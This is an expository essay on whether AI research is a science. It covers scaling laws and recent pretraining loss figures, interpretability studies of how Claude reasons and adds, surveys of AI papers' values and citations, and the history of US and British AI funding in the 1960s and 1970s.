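A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Language models read and produce text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting the next one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The average error over many tokens is the model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity.

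In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their fits was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connection strengths, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. No model could get below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for limited model size and limited data. Halving the size penalty requires a model nearly 8 times larger, and halving the data penalty requires about 12 times as much text.

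The formula implied that developers were spending too much of their computation on size. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can train a smaller model on more text with the same amount of computation. DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher, and Hoffmann's group trained a smaller one, Chinchilla, with about as much computation.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
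|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on the great majority of tests, although it was a quarter of the size. This confirmed a real prediction, because the fit was based on models with at most about 16 billion parameters and the result went against what most developers were doing.

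### The break of February 2026

Companies seldom publish the losses of their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes training a language model as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well can store it compactly by recording only what it failed to predict. He thinks most of the varied techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from this one "much simpler and less interpretable process".

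METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures two days later. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times faster.

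Steady growth along a fixed scaling law can't produce that shape. Suppose a developer doubles both its model's size and the amount of training text every year. By Hoffmann's formula, the size penalty shrinks by about 21 per cent a year and the data penalty by about 18 per cent. Each year's reduction is a percentage of a smaller amount, so the loss falls more slowly each year. The constants would differ for OpenAI's code, but any curve of this form flattens in the same way. For the decline to speed up, either OpenAI's resources must have jumped or the curve must have moved.

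gw (2026) defends the first explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep section reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last.

There is good evidence that scaling curves move. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These models used tens of thousands of times less computation than Chinchilla, so the exact ratios may not hold for large models. Still, a scaling law evidently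 describes only one combination of design and data, and companies keep changing both.

The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. He also notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

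Loss can miss large differences in capability, which is a serious limitation for a law of intelligence. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, who led an influential early study of scaling laws in 2020, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure what models gain in the later stage, when they learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

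Even for the first stage, a developer who knows the loss in advance still can't tell which abilities will come with it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

Interpretability research instead starts with something a model has already done. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains why this research is necessary: "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their methods to a microscope and apply them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

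One example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence from its training text.

Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because most respond to several unrelated things. The model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features correspond to something a person can name. For instance, one group becomes active for text about Texas, and another when the next word is likely to be a capital city. The researchers then traced which features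 increased the activity of which others, discarded the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings.

The resulting diagram contained the two-step route. The Dallas features activated the Texas features. The word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

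But the diagram showed the imitation, which doesn't match Claude exactly. So it was a hypothesis about Claude, and the researchers tested it by changing the activity inside Claude itself.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, while Texas features stay much the same |
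| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Suppress Texas and activate California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. The researchers had found the California features by studying a similar sentence about Oakland. If Claude had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", inserting California at the intermediate step should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers also substituted places that aren't American states, and some of these substitutions needed a stronger intervention.

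They chose their labels and groups before taking any measurements, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. Rahimi and Recht had asked for this kind of experiment.

In another case, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, and suppressing them there changed the ending. The result is more persuasive because the researchers had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

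Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and each diagram shows only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. Some of their internal checks are also weaker than they look, because the procedure guarantees part of the result. They give the most weight to changes in the model's final output.

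### Several ways to add

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows how foreign a model's mechanisms can be, using addition as an example. Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. Claude instead has a feature that acts like an entry in a lookup table: when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. A separate set of features estimates roughly how large the sum is, and together they give 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5.

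When asked how it added two numbers to get 95, Claude describes carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. In the 1950s, Newell and colleagues warned against asking people to theorise about their own minds. The warning evidently applies to models too, though here the researchers could look inside the model and see that its explanation was wrong.

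Other networks add differently. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work on a small network that had learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock. Its designers hadn't given it any trigonometry, but it learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation. If the count restarts at 10, then 5 is half a turn and 7 is seven-tenths of a turn. Together they make one full turn and two-tenths, so the answer is 2.

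Researchers can sometimes understand the whole mechanism of a small network. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, fully verified how one transformer adds whole numbers, including the rare cases where errors are easy to miss. They then put that transformer inside a larger network and trained the combined network to subtract as well. The combined network reused much of the addition mechanism. Nobody has done anything close to this for a commercial language model.

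### Nguyen's three kinds of rigour

These findings are too systematic to be alchemy, but they don't resemble a mature science either. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigour that help to show where the findings fall short. *Conceptual rigour* is clarity about terms and basic assumptions. *Epistemic rigour* consists of the methods that produce reliable knowledge, such as proof and controlled experiment. *Operational rigour* is the testing, monitoring and sound design that make a system work dependably.

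Engineers can make an aircraft dependable partly because they understand why it flies. Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigour substitutes for such understanding. Developers measure a model's performance, train it to do better on that measure and repeat, without needing a theory of what the model is doing. By contrast, people could follow every step of a symbolic AI program, but it broke down outside a carefully restricted setting. Nguyen therefore sees the present lack of understanding as a feature of deep learning that a later approach might not share.

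Nguyen divides epistemic rigour into reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Scaling laws are among his few examples of real predictive success, since they have held over many orders of magnitude. Another is a mathematical theory of networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. No such network exists, but developers can use the theory to adjust the speed of learning as they build larger networks. Most other regularities hold only under conditions close to those in which researchers found them. Nguyen contrasts this with gravity, which works the same way on a falling object as on the Moon.

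Explanation is less advanced. A physiologist can usually discuss the heart without discussing atoms, but a researcher who finds odd behaviour in a network often can't tell whether to look at its neurons, its layers, its training data or the training procedure. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Nguyen also suggests that some of a network's computations may have no short description that a person could understand. The Dallas and addition cases show that some computations do have one, but with success on only a quarter of prompts, many others may not.

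Nguyen considers reproducibility a relative strength of AI, because researchers can copy code, data and models exactly. That advantage disappears when a company keeps all three to itself. OpenAI's loss figures come from private models tested on private code, so an outsider can reanalyse the numbers, as METR did, but can't repeat the measurement.

### Particular products or general principles

The main objection to this revival is that it explains particular products rather than intelligence. Nguyen points out that AI researchers make the things they study, and that each new generation of models has new abilities and new ways to fail. Anthropic had already replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku with better models by the time many people read about how it arrived at the answer "Austin". An account of how it did so may be correct and still be more useful for fixing that model than for explaining thought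 in general. Whether people find state capitals in a similar way is a separate question that requires evidence about people.

Biologists face a milder version of the problem when they study fruit flies to learn about other animals, because animals inherited much of their machinery from common ancestors. Language models resemble one another because companies use the same transformer design, similar training methods and much of the same text. If a dozen models all represent "Texas" internally before answering "Austin", that might reveal something about intelligence, or only about transformers trained on internet text.

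One reply is that general principles come from comparing systems. Nobody could have worked out aerodynamics by studying a single wing. When systems with different designs and training arrive at the same solution, the best explanation is probably something about the problem itself. McCarthy reasoned this way when he said that chess seems to require any player, human or machine, to look ahead.

So far the comparisons give this reply modest support. The addition networks don't share one mechanism, although their tasks weren't identical. But the small network in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* learned each digit of the answer partly independently, and Claude also works out the last digit separately. This similarity could reflect a general principle about breaking a problem into parts, or it could equally come from decimal notation, in which case the networks have learned a fact about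 how people write numbers.

Scaling laws are better candidates, because curves of the same general form fit networks of very different sizes. If Pachocki is right that intelligence comes from compression, they might even describe something that holds beyond neural networks, but that is still a conjecture. Hoffmann's group obtained the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 by fitting a curve rather than deriving them from a theory of learning. Comparing scores across companies is also difficult because, as Mowshowitz notes, the scores depend on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

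The reply would be much stronger if researchers found the same principles in systems unrelated to the transformer, such as a game-playing program that learned without human text, or an animal. So far, they understand a few mechanisms in detail and can reliably forecast one kind of error. This is more than Michie had in 1973, and it bears much more directly on his general theory of intelligence than on how people think.

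## What surveys of papers and citations show

So far, most of the evidence about how AI research changed has come from prominent researchers describing their own field, usually while defending a position in it. A better test is to examine a large number of papers. A few people have tried this, some by asking the same questions about every paper and others by counting how often the papers cite each field.

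### Almost every paper at one conference

Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed the papers from the 1990 American national conference on AI in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen 1991). A single reader classified 150 of the 160 papers, leaving out those he didn't understand or couldn't fit into the scheme.

The scheme records each paper's aim and how its authors tried to convince readers they had achieved it. An *algorithm* here is a single procedure, while a *system* combines several components to do a job its designers think is too big for one algorithm. A paper can count in several rows.

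| What the paper does | Papers out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Defines or extends a formal model | 72 |
| Proves theorems about a model | 49 |
| Presents an algorithm | 84 |
| Analyses an algorithm | 61 |
| Presents a system | 45 |
| Analyses a system | 21 |
| Gives at least one example | 133 |
| Describes trials beyond a single example | 63 |
| Measures performance | 38 |
| Checks how wide a range of problems the technique covers | 4 |
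| Compares the strengths of different techniques | 24 |
| States a hypothesis or prediction | 25 |
| Follows up or explains a result | 18 |
| Reports an unexpected result | 8 |
| Reports a negative result | 4 |

Only 45 papers, or 30 per cent, demonstrated performance in any of the three ways in the table (measuring it, checking coverage or comparing techniques). The standard was low, since a paper passed if its authors had taken one kind of measurement over a reasonably large sample of problems.

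Even fewer papers, 17 per cent, offered a hypothesis or prediction. Claims that a technique works did not count, and neither did worst-case analyses, which give the longest an algorithm could take but not how it will perform on ordinary problems. One prediction that did count came from an experiment with a simulated agent that considered only options compatible with its existing intentions. This filter made the agent perform worse, but less so when its surroundings changed quickly. The experimenters therefore suggested that the filter would help if the surroundings changed even faster, a prediction that further trials could show to be false.

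The papers fell into two groups that hardly overlapped. Cohen called 104 of them *model-centred*, because they dealt with formal models and algorithms, and 37 *system-centred*. Eight were hybrids, and one fitted neither group. About three-quarters of the model-centred papers used abstract puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, or no example at all. Most of the system-centred and hybrid papers used real-world problems or simulations of them.

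The system-centred papers addressed more realistic problems than the model-centred ones but reported less testing. Of the 37 system-centred papers, 15 described only a single worked example. Among papers that reported repeated trials, 91 per cent of the model-centred ones demonstrated performance, compared with 36 per cent of the system-centred ones. Only two of the 25 papers with hypotheses were system-centred.

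Cohen began his discussion of these papers with McCarthy's phrase "Look Ma, no hands". He argued that demonstrating a system doesn't explain why it works or when it will fail. He thought researchers understood a system when they could predict, at least roughly, how a change in its design or surroundings would affect its behaviour. He praised a paper by Oren Etzioni, who thought that a learning program succeeded because of a particular structure in the problems it was given. Etzioni tested this by removing the structure from one problem, and the program did worse.

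Not everyone accepted this standard. Matt Ginsberg, another AI researcher, told Cohen that AI was like medieval chemistry, in which nobody would turn lead into gold until someone invented nuclear physics. He thought AI theorists were trying to invent the equivalent of nuclear physics and that it was too early to build systems. Ginsberg compared AI to alchemy 26 years before Rahimi did in his speech, but he wanted more theory, whereas Rahimi and Recht mostly wanted better experiments.

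The survey's main weakness is that only one person classified the papers. Cohen admitted he had no evidence that a second reader would classify them the same way, and asked for volunteers to find out. The hardest decision was whether to count a loose discussion of a system as analysis. He also worried about bias, but he had expected system-centred papers to demonstrate performance more often and found the opposite, so his expectations didn't determine that result. Conference papers are also short, and researchers may have published their more careful work elsewhere. A different reader might have found hypotheses in 12 or 25 per cent of the papers, but probably not in most of them.

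The weak scientific practices that Rahimi and Recht criticised in 2017 are therefore older than deep learning, though they may have got worse since 1990.

The survey doesn't settle whether Langley was right that the field had declined. He dated the loss of its original aims to the 1980s and 1990s, and the survey covers only one year in the middle of that period, so it can't show what came before. Its scheme also has no question about whether a paper tries to explain human or animal thinking. The survey is therefore evidence of how scientifically AI researchers worked, but not of which of the founders' aims they were pursuing.

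### What authors present as desirable

Three decades later, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied what machine learning researchers value. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), they took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every property that the paper presented as desirable.

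Performance was the most common value, presented as desirable in 96 of the 100 papers. It was followed by generalization (89 per cent), building on past work (88 per cent), quantitative evidence (85 per cent), efficiency (84 per cent) and novelty (77 per cent). In these papers generalization usually meant that a model also performed well on other data or tasks, though it can also be a scientific value, since a good theory covers many cases. Because only four papers were exceptions, performance must have been a common value even in 2008 and 2009, before neural networks returned to favour.

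Birhane and colleagues had two people annotate 40 per cent of the papers, which Cohen couldn't do. The pairs agreed 87 per cent of the time, though some of that agreement was probably easy because the values were plainly absent. Their score on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was 0.45 (1 is perfect), which counts as moderate. They agreed more about which values were the most common overall, so the ranking of values is more reliable than the label on any one sentence.

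Cohen's 30 per cent and this 96 per cent measure different things, so they don't establish that interest in performance tripled. Cohen recorded whether researchers had measured performance, while Birhane's team recorded whether they presented it as a good thing, which an author can do without measuring it. Cohen also covered nearly every paper at one conference, whereas Birhane's team deliberately chose influential papers, which may owe their citations to methods that others could reuse. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but these two studies are not enough to work out how much.

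Birhane and colleagues also found that 68 per cent of the papers mentioned no societal need, and only 4 per cent rigorously connected the research to one. This complicates the idea that AI turned into applied engineering. Authors mostly justified their projects by the needs of other machine learning researchers, such as a faster method, a new test or a theory of networks with several layers. When they sought understanding, it was often of their own methods. They valued performance highly but said little about who would use their work, even as the share of papers with corporate authors more than doubled between the two periods.

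*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applied the same approach to far more papers. Jiang, August and colleagues defined ten values, one of which was understanding a phenomenon or grounding work in theory. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, used them to develop programs that detect each value from the words in a sentence, and ran the programs on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while operating systems papers stressed efficiency and performance.

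Seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from AI-related subfields over the decade. The researchers took this to mean that authors had learned to state their values more clearly. If so, a rise in one value needn't mean that anyone cares about it more. The method may also be biased, because Birhane's team had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured easy-to-spot values. Understanding is probably harder to detect than performance, which authors often signal with words such as "outperforms".

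### When AI papers stopped citing psychology

Citations are easier to count than values, and the records go back further. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a large publication database to trace AI's references to other fields since 1950. Early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The references to geography and art are surprising, and may reflect how the database labels old publications more than what the founders read. A short summary of the work, *evolution of AI*, lists a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among the trends.

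References to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell steadily until 1990, according to New Savanna's *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), a blog post that reproduces one of the charts. If that is right, the title is a little misleading, because most of the fall came before 1990, while symbolic programs led the field and long before machine learning took over. Langley would then have dated the loss of interest in explaining minds about twenty years too late, though the dates could still be right for the loss of breadth.

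A reader of the post objected that AI may no longer need psychology, using the comparison to aeroplanes and birds. The blogger replied that AI researchers still make confident claims about what people can and can't do, so they ought to know the evidence. Engineers can reasonably ignore psychology when building a machine, but they need it if they claim that the machine thinks as people do.

The early record is also thin. *On the Evolution of A.I. and Machine Learning* (Audibert, Lemos and colleagues, 2023), a study of citations between AI conferences, notes that the first international AI conference, in 1969, published 63 papers. Six papers from a single laboratory with an interest in psychology would have been almost a tenth of the total. A handful of laboratories did much of the early work, so a peak in the 1960s may partly reflect what Newell, Simon and their students were reading.

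### The citation diversity index

The most detailed citation study covers natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed about 77,000 papers and the 3.1 million citations in them. They sorted the cited works into 23 fields and measured the spread with a *citation field diversity index*:

index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₃²)

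Each p is the share of citations that goes to one field. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to the same field and close to 1 if citations are spread evenly over all 23.

Here are two invented reference lists, one for an older paper and one for a newer paper.

| Field | Older paper: references (share) | Newer paper: references (share) |
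|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 12 (0.60) | 33 (0.825) |
| Linguistics | 4 (0.20) | 3 (0.075) |
| Psychology | 3 (0.15) | 3 (0.075) |
| Mathematics | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.025) |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

For the older paper, the squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.425, so the index is 0.575. For the newer paper, they add up to 0.6925, so the index is 0.3075. These values are very close to those Wahle and colleagues give for the whole field, where the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

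Yet the newer paper cites just as much psychology as the older one, and almost as much linguistics. The index fell because the newer paper cites 21 more works of computer science. It would also fall if researchers had stopped reading psychology altogether, so the index alone can't show whether they lost interest in neighbouring fields or produced more work in their own. It treats all fields alike, so replacing the three psychology papers with three on geology wouldn't change it.

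*Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) applies the same formula to individual reference lists under an older name, the Gini–Simpson index. It reports a value only if at least ten references, and at least half of the list, have a known subject. This is sensible because one reference can change the result a lot in a very short list.

The abstract of *We are Who We Cite* reports the index's fall from 0.58 to 0.31 without specifying whether it covers incoming or outgoing citations. In the body, Wahle and colleagues give 0.31 for incoming citations, which measure who reads language research. For outgoing citations, which measure what language researchers read, they report a smaller fall of about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. But they also report that 83 per cent of outgoing citations went to computer science in 2020, which limits the index to at most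 1 − 0.83², or 0.31. These figures don't quite fit together, but outgoing citations clearly became more concentrated in computer science, which had received only about 54 per cent of them in 1990.

Growth may explain some of this change, since a young field has little of its own work to cite. In 1980 only one in twenty citations in language-processing papers went to other language-processing papers, and by 2020 it was two in five. By 2022 the rate had only reached the average for all 23 fields, which also suggests that the field was maturing. But Wahle and colleagues point out that other fields were growing too, and that their average outgoing index rose by 0.08 while that of language processing fell.

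The shift among citations to fields outside computer science is harder to explain by growth. Linguistics received 60 per cent of these citations in 2000 and 27 per cent in 2020, as one would expect if methods like Jelinek's had made grammar seem unnecessary. Mathematics gained most of the share that linguistics lost. Psychology's share also rose, but over the whole period it received less than 3 per cent of all citations from language papers, about five percentage points less than it receives from the average field.

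### Since ChatGPT

Psychology's gains seem to have continued with large language models. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,962 papers about language models from leading conferences and one journal, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. About a quarter of them, 1,006, cited at least one work of psychology. The number of such citations began to rise in March 2023, climbed quickly from July, and grew more slowly by late 2024. Some of that rise must reflect the growing number of people writing about language models.

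A citation can reveal little about an author's aims, as the list of most-cited works shows. Four of the top ten are about measurement, including two on statistics for checking whether people who label the same data agree. Birhane's team used a version of one of these statistics to check its annotators. A researcher who cites such a statistic has borrowed a useful tool from psychology but needn't be interested in how minds work. Three other works are about *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, including a famous paper on whether chimpanzees have it. Citations of these works are closer to the founders' interests, though many are in papers that test whether a language model has the ability, not how people acquire it.

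*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers papers on language, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cited its own work between 2.1 and 2.7 times as often as it would have if citations had been spread evenly, and papers on language and vision were especially unlikely to cite each other. This supports Langley's description of a field broken into specialities, even though researchers in all three communities now use much the same neural networks. But an even spread is an unrealistic baseline, since researchers in every field cite their own colleagues most.

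In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that AI's subfields had come to rely less on their own earlier work and more on other disciplines. This is nearly the opposite of what Wahle's team found for language processing. The two studies cover different papers and use different measures, and Li's begins twenty years later, after much of the decline that Wahle's team measured. Until someone applies both measures to the same papers, it isn't safe to say that AI as a whole is still becoming more inward-looking.

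### A study that could settle it

Even with better data, citation counts from AI conferences couldn't show whether researchers lost interest in minds or those studying them moved to other conferences. Suppose that in 1970 a tenth of the people at AI conferences were testing programs against human behaviour, and that by 1985 they had all moved to cognitive science conferences. References to psychology in AI papers would fall sharply, although nobody had changed their mind. Lighthill predicted a separation much like this.

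Separating the two would require applying one coding scheme to randomly chosen papers from every decade since the 1950s, including papers from psychology and cognitive science journals and conferences. At least two people would independently record which of the founders' aims each paper states, whether it compares a program with people or animals, and whether it makes a prediction that could fail. They would also need to follow individual authors across decades to distinguish those who changed aims from those who only changed conferences. None of the studies above does this, though Cohen supplies a good test for hypotheses, and Jiang and August's team has shown how to extend hand-coding to a very large collection.

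A survey of a hundred papers from each decade and discipline would be enough to detect a fall from, say, 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The early decades would be the hardest to sample, because there may be barely a hundred suitable papers from the 1950s.

The results would help to decide between the rival accounts. If Langley is right, the share of AI papers that compare programs with people should have dropped in the 1980s and 1990s. If Newell remembered correctly, it should have been low from the beginning. If Lighthill's forecast was right, it should have fallen at AI conferences while the same kind of work continued in psychology and cognitive science. And if science is returning through the study of trained models, far more than 17 per cent of recent papers should contain a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

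## How funders and markets redirected research

Many of the researchers who think AI lost its way blame money. Nilsson wrote that researchers had left the field's original goal for applied work in business and defence, Langley named commercial success as one cause of the decline, and Minsky thought researchers hid their failures to keep investors. If they are right, research should have changed direction when the funding did, and some of it did in the 1970s and 1980s. But AI papers began citing psychology less in the mid-1960s, when the field's main funder was asking for almost nothing in return.

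### ARPA's open-ended support

Early AI research was cheap. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), McCarthy and Minsky started their project at MIT in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students. IBM had helped launch the field but soon lost interest, and an internal IBM report from about 1960 opposed broad support for AI.

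In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, who had taught at MIT. He told his superiors that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it would lead to better command-and-control systems. He defined the subject so broadly that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could mostly work on what they liked. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and had few specific objectives for it. Licklider later returned to MIT to run Project MAC, then went back to ARPA for a second term. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that this might seem too cozy today. He adds that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

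None of this pushed researchers towards products, but it may have moved them away from psychology. Newell and Simon had begun their joint work at Carnegie in a business school that specialised in quantitative social science, where much of the work was explaining human decisions. As ARPA's money arrived, AI at Carnegie moved from the business school into what became a separate computer science department. Newell recalled that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". A funder can change a field's aims just by paying for it to grow in one department rather than another. The timing fits the peak in psychology citations, though early citation data are sparse and other things were changing too.

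### The cut to machine translation

Other sponsors were less patient. The military had funded machine translation from early on, and in 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed the field's progress for the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. It found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for the work then largely ended.

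The committee recommended supporting linguistics as a science, without judging it by whether it would soon help anyone translate. The first big cut fell on applied engineering because the application had failed. Researchers could reasonably have concluded that promising a useful product was riskier than promising to understand something.

### What the Mansfield Amendment changed

Accounts of the 1970s often say that Congress then forced ARPA to fund only military applications. The laws themselves are less dramatic.

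In section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), Congress barred the Defense Department from spending that year's research funds on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The section is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. He said the department had spent $400 million in the past year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today, defence officials replied that this was the total for all fairly basic research, much of which served current or possible military needs.

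Mansfield then asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out how the department had applied the rule. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970) reports that the department had given its reviewers no criteria. Navy reviewers first rejected five of 200 general physics projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47. The Navy also dropped a fourteen-year study of tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors don't stay in the service long enough to benefit.

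The army, navy and air force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million that year, about 2 per cent of the available research funds. This figure understates the loss, because most projects received their money in instalments over several years. According to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, the Defense Department also went beyond what the law required by applying Section 203 to some money left over from earlier years. But ARPA, the main funder of AI, disqualified none of its own projects. The auditors thought ARPA had been too lenient, and questioned a project that was spending nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural science.

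The strict rule covered one year's funds. In *Public Law 91-441* (1970), Congress replaced it with a requirement that research have "a potential relationship" to a military function, and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. Almost any computing project could pass that test. Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* reported that Mansfield thought the new wording was worse than no amendment because it let the department decide for itself. Congress later made a version of the weaker rule permanent, according to a note in the US Code (2011).

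Haigh, like many other writers, dates the ban to 1973. The defence authorisation act of that November, *Public Law 93-155* (1973), has no such clause. Congress could have put one in the separate act that appropriated the money, but the rule people describe closely matches the 1969 amendment. Perhaps they have merged the amendment with the tougher management that followed. The amendment made officials expect to have to defend ARPA's AI projects, though it did not cut them directly.

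### Who lost funds in the 1970s

Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which made it easier for outsiders to question. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, but that ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. This is consistent with McCarthy's complaint that American laboratories had to turn to short-range projects.

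Robotics did worse. After Lighthill's attack on AI in Britain, the Defense Department set up a panel to review DARPA's programme, and DARPA moved money out of robot research. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built Shakey, suffered most visibly. Peter Hart, one of the inventors of the A* route-finding method, had worked on the robot. When the money ran out, he became known for PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geologists, then ran an AI laboratory for an oil-services company and in 1983 co-founded an expert-system business. His career is one of the clearest cases of a funder turning a researcher from a general machine towards a specialised one. The cause is still in some doubt, because the AI researcher Saul Amarel denied that Lighthill's survey had any effect in the United States.

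Roberts wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 spoken words from any speaker, but his advisers, including Newell, recommended 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. One Carnegie Mellon system came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test it, and DARPA ended the programme in the middle of the decade. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

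In Britain, the funding cuts hurt Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh most. These and other cuts are why many writers call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", when money and interest collapsed.

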